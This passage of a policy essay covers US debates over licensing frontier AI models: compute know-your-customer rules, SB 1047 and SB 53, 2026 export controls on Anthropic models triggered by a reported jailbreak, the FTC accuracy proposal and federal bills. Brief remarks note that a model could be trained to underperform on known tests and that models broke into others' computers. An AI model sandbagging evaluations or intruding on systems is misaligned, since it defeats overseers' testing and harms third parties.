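A licensing requirement for training models has little effect unless the agency can detect unlicensed training. The biggest companies train in their own data centers, which are hard to hide. For developers that rent chips from cloud companies, the usual proposal is a know-your-customer rule, which would require computing providers to identify their customers and keep records on them. The idea comes from banking, where such checks help investigators trace illicit money.

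President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) took a step in this direction. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

How intrusive such a rule is depends mostly on where it starts. Suppose a graduate student rents eight chips for a week, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. She uses

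8 × 168 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

or about one fifty-thousandth of 10²⁶. A rule for customers near that threshold would never touch her, while a rule for all customers would create a file on her. Counting operations doesn't require anyone to read her data, since the provider already measures chip-hours to bill her.

The risk of evasion is a reason to lower the threshold for reporting. Dunmore, the imaginary developer, could split its run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations among four providers, each of which would see only 5 × 10²⁵. To catch this, the agency would have to pool the providers' records or require reports on much smaller jobs. Reports from 10²⁴ operations upward would still cover only customers who spend at least about $1.4 million on a job. But providers would also have to distinguish training from other heavy work, such as running a chatbot, which would require them to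 look more closely at what the chips are doing.

Chips can also report roughly where they are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away:

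200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000

That can show that a chip hasn't been smuggled to another continent, but it doesn't identify the building or the user. A check that used satellite positioning or logged the chip's work would reveal far more.

American law gives weak protection to records of this kind. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer has no Fourth Amendment right in the records the bank keeps about him, even when a statute forces the bank to keep them. The Court made an exception for cell phone location histories in 2018, but it is unclear whether judges would extend it to cloud computing. Unless Congress wrote protections into the law, officials might be able to get a know-your-customer file without a warrant.

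### EFF's objection to California's SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 included a know-your-customer rule for operators of computing clusters. In a March 2024 letter to the state senate's judiciary committee, EFF (2024) objected that operators would have to collect personal information, keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general or a new state office on request. The bill also required operators to have a way to shut down a model. EFF said the bill didn't make clear how officials could demand the records or a shutdown, which "opens the door to troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses. EFF's formal position was still "support if amended."

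The privacy part of this objection is easier to answer than the part about control. SB 1047's rule applied to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have affected companies and hardly any individuals. Operators would have had to keep records of their compliance for seven years. Those records could easily include customers' details, but a legislature could fix the problem by shortening the period and requiring a court order for access.

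Better record-keeping rules would not limit the shutdown power. The attorney general could use a single order to cut off a model that millions of people use, without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. EFF's 2024 worry came true in June 2026, when a different government used a different law to order a shutdown.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Federal agencies had relied on Anthropic's models in classified systems for years. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans, and the Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk." According to EFF, the designation effectively banned agencies and government contractors from doing business with Anthropic and would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

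In March a federal court issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the sanctions while the case went on. EFF and other civil liberties organizations had filed a friend-of-the-court brief asking for it. On June 18 EFF filed another, supporting Anthropic's request for a final ruling without a trial. EFF argued that the sanctions violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for the company's public refusal.

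The Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere if it objected to Anthropic's terms, and there is a respectable argument that elected governments, rather than software companies, should decide how a country fights. But the supply chain designation also pressed other companies to drop Anthropic. Congress wrote the supply chain rules for products that an adversary might sabotage, which makes them a poor fit for a company that openly states what it won't do.

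The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance. If Anthropic had needed a license for its next model, officials could have delayed it until the company agreed, without putting the demand in writing, and competitors would have noticed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, reports that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, since it could also have seen a business opportunity in its rival's trouble.

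### Eighteen days in June

In the spring of 2026 the administration was undecided about how much control it wanted over new models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump first delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a slimmer version that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

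A few days before the export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He wanted to limit the power to four kinds of risk and guard it against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, quotes the passage and concludes that Anthropic directly asked for the controls. Anthropic did ask for a blocking power, but the government used one without the outside assessment or the safeguards Amodei had proposed.

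The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. A senior administration official, speaking to Fox Business, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

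The Commerce Department's export controls of June 12 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models worldwide. (EFF's post attributes the controls to an executive order, but they came in a letter from the department.) On June 26 the department let approved companies and agencies, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. Michael Aaron Cody notes in Foreign Policy In Focus that the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

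It is hard to say whether this was retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and the department backed down once Anthropic improved its safeguards, which fits a real security concern. But the department left similar models from other companies alone, and another part of the same government was already fighting Anthropic in court. EFF calls the Pentagon's sanctions "clear retaliation" but allowed that the department's controls might have been "simply a misguided security measure." The Center for American Progress also accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos.

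No criteria had been published, so outsiders could not compare the jailbreak with a standard. They had only a confidential letter that leaked to the press four days later.

The shutdown also harmed security. EFF cites an open letter in which cybersecurity experts and executives said the controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws in their software. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, called the administration's approach "volatile" in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and said it undercut safety efforts abroad. Two free-market analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, disliked Anthropic's regulatory strategy but objected to a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head." In a post quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, they predicted that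 companies would slow down new models to avoid the same treatment.

### A review that is voluntary on paper

The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had meanwhile set up a review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and codebreaking agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models." The director consults other officials and relies on classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The order sets no compute or revenue threshold.

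A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners," whom the government helps choose. The public may wait longer, because this early-access stage comes after the 30 days. The order told officials to work out the details within 60 days.

They finished in early August, but the White House decided to keep the framework secret. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text explicitly leaves open models alone after release, and it relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces." Some companies got to read it, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. This supports EFF's older complaint that government permission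 favors big companies.

On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts to make AI innovative and safe but said the review process must be public. The framework was still secret on October 6, when Democrats pressed the White House about it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). A week later, Conner listed among the open questions whether developers in the program may share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on such sharing and was still publishing tests of OpenAI's newest models in December.

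The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, but not to hide which models have to take them. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests choosing which models to test by a published measure of computing power or capability, and classifying only the hacking tests.

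Critics call the program de facto licensing because they doubt that a developer can refuse. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter essay, explains how developers can be pressured to take part without being threatened. The threshold is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Taking part also becomes a competitive advantage because the government helps choose who gets early access.

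The export controls added a threat. Suppose a 30-day review would delay a Dunmore model that will earn $2 million a day, which costs the company $60 million. If Dunmore refuses, the government might shut down its existing models for 18 days, and those earn $20 million a day, for a loss of $360 million. Refusing is worth it only if the chance of a shutdown is below

60 ÷ 360 ≈ 17 percent

Two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, few executives would have bet on odds like that.

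OpenAI's next release fits this account. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" but complied. On July 8, according to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. OpenAI waited 12 days for that permission, behaving as if it needed a license, whatever the order calls the program.

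Still, this is one company and one model. OpenAI may have agreed that a gradual release was safer, or valued its relationship with a large customer. The case for the label became stronger in October, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information that export controls could rein in AI labs. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. An official had now described the June controls as a tool for managing companies.

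The informal arrangement may also be harder to challenge than a formal license. Just Security, a national security law journal, predicts that courts would immediately frustrate a mandatory permit system without a statute behind it. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. Its users would find a challenge even harder, because they may never learn what the government asked for.

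The Center for American Progress gives examples of what officials could do in secret. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested, or demand changes to a model's outputs. There is no evidence that any of these hypotheticals has happened, but nobody outside the program could rule them out.

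### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

The fear that officials would interfere with models' answers was better founded. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on "the suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems." Under the proposal, a company could be liable for deceiving consumers if "undisclosed ideological objectives" shaped its model's answers. The FTC also suggested that state anti-discrimination laws such as Colorado's could force models to produce false results, and that complying with them might therefore count as deception.

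The ACLU (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the policy. Its comment first distinguishes what a model expresses from what people use it to do. For example, under OpenAI's published rules, ChatGPT should avoid gore and answer factual questions from reliable sources. The ACLU regards such choices as editorial decisions, like a newspaper's, which the government may not correct to balance the marketplace of ideas. The ACLU argues that mandatory disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, because the FTC would have wide discretion to decide which choices a company had failed to explain well enough.

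Rejecting job applicants because of their race or sex, by contrast, is conduct, even when software does it. The ACLU therefore denies that discrimination laws make models lie. It adds that biased software is often already inaccurate. For example, LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm favored men because they hunted for jobs more aggressively, which has nothing to do with their qualifications.

EFF joined a separate call for the FTC to drop its AI policy proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth." The ACLU's objection to officials who rebalance ideas is similar.

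The FTC's concern has some basis. A company that advertises a neutral model and secretly trains it to favor one party has misled its customers, and the ACLU welcomes FTC action against deceptive marketing of AI models. As an example of existing law applied to automated tools, the ACLU cites the agency's case against RealPage, whose tenant screening tool wrongly tied some potential tenants to criminal records. A court can check whether a tenant has a criminal record, but it has no such way to decide whether immigration is good for the country. An agency that claims to know the accurate answer to that question will tend to share the president's opinion.

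The ACLU's distinction also bears on licensing, because its comment lists cyberattacks among the uses of AI that may count as conduct, which can be regulated. This doesn't commit the ACLU to a license, or to any other rule on frontier models. But a license that tested only a model's ability to break into networks would fit its reasoning much better than one that tested a model's answers. Officials with power over release could still use the narrower license to get what the FTC wanted. A company can fight a deception case while its model stays on the market, but it can't sell a model that is still waiting for a license.

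### Would a statute be safer?

The administration did all this without a licensing law. The Pentagon used purchasing rules, Commerce used export rules and the FTC proposed to use consumer protection law, all of which Congress had written for other purposes. Officials can therefore intervene in frontier AI even if Congress passes no law on it. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested in June that the Fable ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI, and so far that has been about right.

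A statute could have prevented some of the damage by specifying the level of hacking ability that justifies a restriction and requiring Commerce to publish its reasons. Anthropic could then have shown that the jailbreak fell short of that level, or fixed it sooner. A range of milder measures would also have helped. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for steps between inaction and a shutdown. One such step is limiting a model to vetted customers, and Commerce adopted something similar two weeks late.

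An independent agency is a less reliable safeguard. Congress designed the FTC as a bipartisan commission whose members the president could remove only for cause. Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the remaining Republicans later proposed the policy on accuracy. Drafters of an AI law shouldn't assume that its agency would stay independent under a president who wanted to control it.

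Courts did better, but they were slow, and retaliation can work even when the victim would eventually win. The March injunction protected Anthropic from the Pentagon's sanctions, but the export controls ended before a judge ruled on the lawsuit against them. For a developer with a three-month lead, an 18-day delay would use up a fifth of it.

A new statute would not by itself remove the old powers, either. A president who couldn't refuse a license under the new law could still use existing export powers by sending a letter. The Center for American Progress proposes the right remedy. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override, "regardless of the authority used."

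Those limits leave one difference between a license and a power to block. Under a license, an official can punish a developer by leaving the application pending or asking for more tests, and a judge has no decision to review. Under a power to block, delay favors the developer, and the government has to give a reason when it acts. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would reduce this difference, but it could let a dangerous model through.

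The events of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against unlimited discretion and weaker evidence against licensing. They give someone who fears retaliation a reason to prefer a power to block releases over licensing. But someone who thinks the next open model could cause a disaster might reasonably accept the extra risk of abuse that comes with licensing, since a court can lift an unjust delay but nobody can recall weights once they are released.

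## What the groups have done about American frontier AI bills

Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have put safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On March 26, EFF (2024) wrote to the chair of the California Senate's judiciary committee and called its position "support if amended," but the amendment it asked for would have removed nearly all of those duties.

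### "Support if amended"

Besides regulating developers, SB 1047 would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. EFF wrote that it couldn't support the bill as written and suggested amending it "to focus on the creation of CalCompute." It didn't offer better wording for the safety rules. A bill amended as EFF asked would have contained few or no rules on dangerous models, so EFF was further from supporting SB 1047 than the list of positions alone would suggest.

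Anthropic used the same label for its own letter on SB 1047 but meant something different by it. The changes it listed would still have left a safety law in place. One would have shifted the bill's focus from enforcing rules before any harm occurred to deterring developers from being careless.

EFF called CalCompute, the public computing cluster, a way to deal with "an AI market where only large companies can afford to participate," and urged California to fund it fully so that it wouldn't depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. Public computing is a constructive answer to the worry about concentration, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that a private company had already built.

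The rules EFF wanted to drop were milder than a license. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, explains that a developer first had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination," which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one. The main hazardous capabilities were enabling a weapon that causes mass casualties and enabling at least $500 million in damage, either through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through acts by the model that would be crimes if a person did them.

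A developer that could make the determination had to certify it to a new state office under penalty of perjury. One that couldn't was still allowed to train the model if it secured the model against theft, could shut it down and followed a written testing plan. It could also release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and no official had to approve any of these steps.

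EFF made a good complaint about the bill's vague definitions. The bill counted "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior." If a model deleted the wrong folder and then deleted the backup while trying to fix the mistake, a developer couldn't have known whether to report it. The list of hazardous capabilities also ended with other threats of "comparable severity," and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what metric. The committee's own staff found parts of the bill unclear. By June the text no longer contained the phrases about unsafe behavior, but it still had the catch-all for comparable harms.

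The complaint about criminal penalties was weaker. EFF objected to punishing developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong, calling it "a harsh penalty for failing to predict the future correctly." But perjury in California means swearing to something one knows is false, so an honest mistake isn't perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the meaning of perjury among four points that opponents of the bill got wrong. The bill also gave developers 30 days to correct good-faith errors, which EFF thought too short because problems might take longer to appear. Developers still had some reason to worry, because an executive who had seen one alarming test result among hundreds of good ones might have had to argue with a prosecutor about what she knew.

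EFF also doubted that anyone could build a "safe" model. It borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email tells someone to click on a link, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. That August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open models, made the similar argument that the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note with it.

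These are good arguments against making developers prevent every misuse, but SB 1047 covered only mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and only where the harm would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The comparison with a word processor is also weaker now that models can carry out a break-in themselves.

### Amendments and a veto

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to make it stricter (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The amendments ended the exemption for developers who vouched for their own models. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI."

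That was true in that no official would have approved a model. But if every accredited auditor had refused to certify Dunmore, the imaginary developer, it would have been blocked just as if an agency had denied it a license. Private auditors do have an advantage for anyone who fears retaliation, because Dunmore could have gone to a second auditor after the first refused, though it could also have looked for a lenient one.

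The committee listed EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group that fights surveillance, as "support if amended." In August Wiener amended the bill again, removing the criminal penalties and the proposed Frontier Model Division and replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he wasn't certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The changes resolved EFF's objection to criminal penalties but didn't cut the bill down to CalCompute.

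Even the final version barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and set fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offenses. For the $139 million training run calculated earlier, the maximum fine would have been $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for later ones.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. This second objection resembles EFF's preference for regulating uses, but business groups had argued the same thing, and Newsom didn't credit EFF in his veto message. He also wrote that California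 couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he didn't share EFF's 2023 view that catastrophe was no reason to regulate.

### The laws that chose disclosure

In 2025 Wiener introduced another AI bill, SB 53, which leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain. Because the state can fine companies for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to commit to less.

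As SB 53 moved through the legislature, amendments dropped the independent audits planned for 2030, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law's definition of catastrophe includes the marginal-risk test, because it excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. The law also keeps CalCompute from SB 1047, at least as a plan.

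Some groups that work on privacy and on technology's social effects supported SB 53. The committee's September 2025 list of supporters includes Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy and TechEquity Action, along with labor unions, AI safety organizations and Anthropic. Oakland Privacy had moved from "support if amended" to "support". SB 53 did not require cloud companies to keep records on their customers, which may have made the decision easier for a privacy group.

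The ACLU, EFF, Access Now and EPIC appear on neither the support list nor the opposition list. Their absence doesn't show what they thought, because groups take no position on bills for many reasons, including a shortage of staff. The committee also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York doesn't publish committee lists like California's, so the groups' positions on RAISE are harder to trace, and none of the four organizations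 is known to have campaigned for or against it. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Wiener.

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE in its final form requires a developer to get permission, so EFF's arguments against licensing don't apply to them.

### An alliance against preemption

The rights groups and the safety groups found it easier to agree on opposing a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

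Supporters tried again in November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, sought to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. President Trump endorsed the idea, according to the Office of Senator Markey. The progressive group Demand Progress organized a letter against it that more than 250 organizations signed, including Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Friends of the Earth and the Tech Oversight Project. More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties sent their own letter, MacKenzie reported for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Congress passed the defense bill in December without the ban. Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department moved against Colorado in April.

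The allies opposed a moratorium on state AI laws to protect different laws. For groups that work on discrimination, children or consumer protection, most of the rules are state laws, and Demand Progress warned that a ban would leave Americans unable to hold AI companies accountable when algorithms hurt someone. Safety groups wanted to protect state laws because, in the United States, only state legislatures had put binding duties on frontier developers. A blanket moratorium threatened both sets of laws, so the groups could oppose it together without agreeing about extinction.

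The case for a single federal rule is serious. A model is the same in California and New York, and Anthropic, while supporting SB 53, said that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations." The burden of a patchwork depends on whether the laws conflict or merely differ. Dunmore could satisfy a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York by reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours. It would have a problem if one state required it to publish a test result that another told it to keep secret. SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, which removes duplicate paperwork without erasing any state's protections.

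The alliance faced a harder test in June 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would have overridden state laws for three years in return for federal rules on frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum says the clause targets state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. That would have put SB 53 and RAISE at risk but left most laws on hiring or lending software alone, so a civil rights group could have decided to stay out of the dispute.

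But regulating development and regulating use can overlap. A state that required developers to test hiring software for bias before selling it would be doing both, and a company would surely argue that the federal law overrode the requirement. Civil society, labor and industry groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

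The agendas of safety groups and rights groups had largely merged on preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed preemption. ArcaMax quotes him giving a reason that a rights group could also have given, that states had already done "far more for Americans on issues like child safety and consumer protections."

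### The letter of September 16, 2026

Three months later, some of the same organizations were among the 20 organizations and five individuals who signed a letter to the Senate's leaders, which ARI (2026) published. The signers asked Congress for safety standards that the government writes and can enforce, and for mandatory audits by independent evaluators. They also wanted federal law to set a floor that states could exceed, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They thought whistleblower protection and more rules on children's chatbots deserved attention too, but didn't include them in their minimum demands.

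The signers wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization published the 2023 extinction statement, were unsurprising signers. Common Cause, Demand Progress Action, Public Knowledge, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports also signed. Common Cause works mainly on elections and government ethics, and Public Knowledge on free expression and an open internet. These groups signed even though many advocates in 2023 had treated such language as a distraction or as marketing.

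The ACLU, EFF and Access Now didn't sign the letter, but that doesn't prove they opposed it. The organizers may not have asked them, or they may have agreed with the demands but disliked the wording. EFF was playing down rogue superintelligence that same week, which gave it a reason to hesitate, but it hasn't said that this is why it didn't sign.

The letter also doesn't call for licensing. The signers wanted more examination of models before release, but they didn't say whether developers would then need the government's permission. Congress could meet the letter's demand for standards by requiring a license, or by writing a binding standard, letting developers release models they believed met it, and penalizing developers that were wrong. A group that opposes licensing could therefore have signed without contradicting itself.

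### Putting the burden of proof on developers

A few advocacy groups had gone further than that three years earlier. On August 10, 2023, weeks after EFF warned Congress against a licensing commission, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC released the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), as Accountable Tech (2023) announced. It proposes requiring companies to prove that their systems are not harmful at every stage, including before release.

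The framework is modeled on drug approval. A company tests a compound on animals, applies to begin human trials, runs three phases of them and then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The three groups added that their framework was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'" and that AI rules would need to move faster. But they also wrote that regulators might demand more tests or changes "before approval." Requiring a regulator's approval before a system is released is a form of licensing, regardless of the agency's name.

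These groups were at least as skeptical of extinction warnings as EFF was. They listed talk of extinction and requests for a new agency among the industry's tactics for delaying accountability. A group can therefore distrust those warnings without opposing checks before release. EFF concluded that a licensing agency would serve the industry's executives, while the Zero Trust framework concluded that nobody should accept any of the executives' claims without proof.

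The framework also addresses part of EFF's concern about big companies. It would bar the dominant cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) from owning large commercial AI businesses, much as railroad law once separated the tracks from the companies that shipped goods on them. It would ban some uses of AI, including predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces and fully automated hiring and firing. Its proof requirement covers résumé screeners as well as large language models, so it would have applied to D.K.'s job interview at Intuit. But a small developer would still have to pay for the proof.

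What would count as proof is the difficult part. Suppose testers give a model n independent tasks and it never does anything harmful. They can then be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about

3/n

A model that passes 30,000 tests without a failure could still fail once in every 10,000 tasks. If the public gives it 100 million tasks a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day, and this estimate holds only if the tests resemble what people ask. Drug trials are easier to design because a drug treats a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no particular use. The framework recognizes this difficulty by calling for different tests for different systems, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is needed.

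A workable burden of proof has to specify the harm and the acceptable risk. SB 1047 tried to do roughly that, but EFF, the industry and the committee's own staff complained that its wording was vague. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. An unclear result keeps a model off the market under the Zero Trust framework but allows its release under a law that makes the government prove danger in court.

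TechEquity's AI principles, which the judiciary committee quoted in 2024, take the same position as the framework: the burden of proof "must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers." A year later, TechEquity's advocacy arm supported SB 53, although that law requires no such proof.

### The federal bills of late 2026

By December 2026 Congress had three substantial frontier AI proposals, one of which would require licenses. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, as the September letter had asked. The three journalists call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The coalition can claim some of the credit, but the proposals also followed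 a summer in which models broke into other people's computers, which contributed to the shift.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the licensing bill. Under the act, Dunmore could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. This requirement conflicts directly with EFF's June statement to the House that companies must be able to release models without asking permission. The bill comes closest to the Zero Trust framework, although the framework also covers ordinary hiring software.

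The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when the danger is serious and immediate. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and that the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable for unintended acts by their models against third parties, so if Dunmore's model broke into a stranger's server, the victim could sue the developer.

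Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, anyone could download a model with today's most dangerous abilities about a year before the measures took effect.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. The version she and Obernolte introduced in July required independent audits and transparency reports, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The revised bill includes a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of the main demand in the September letter. Someone who mainly fears a licensing agency may consider the lack of binding standards the bill's best feature.

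All three bills would give the new powers to the Commerce Department, which in June shut off two Anthropic models with a confidential letter. The limits each bill places on the department should matter to anyone who objected to that letter. Jacobs's office promises "due process" in the SAFE AI Act, but what that means in practice will depend largely on the details. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

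MONITOR and the SAFE AI draft were both new that week, so the comparisons with EFF and Zero Trust rest on earlier statements. The groups could respond differently to the bills themselves, especially if the sponsors negotiate. The table lists positions that groups took on frontier rules in their own documents, along with the missing positions that are easiest to misread.

| Group | Document | Date | Position |
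|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Framework for Congress | July 2023 | Against a commission with licensing power; for rules on uses |
| Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC | Zero Trust framework | August 10, 2023 | Companies must prove systems are not harmful before release |
| EFF | Letter on SB 1047 | March 26, 2024 | "Support if amended," with the bill refocused on CalCompute |
| Oakland Privacy | Registered position on SB 1047 | June 2024 | "Support if amended" |
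| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Letter on SB 1047 | August 8, 2024 | Wanted significant changes to protect open-source developers |
| Oakland Privacy, Center for Digital Democracy, TechEquity Action | Registered positions on SB 53 | September 2025 | Support |
| Demand Progress, Mozilla and more than 200 others | Letter on the defense bill | Late 2025 | Against a federal ban on state AI laws |
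| EFF | House testimony | June 2026 | Against requiring permission to release new models |
| Common Cause, Demand Progress Action, Public Knowledge and 17 others | Letter to Senate leaders | September 16, 2026 | For binding federal standards, independent audits and stronger state laws |
| ACLU, EFF, Access Now | Not listed on SB 53 or the Senate letter | September 2025 and September 2026 | Absence shows neither support nor opposition |

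## Europe: rules before release and the dispute over which risks count

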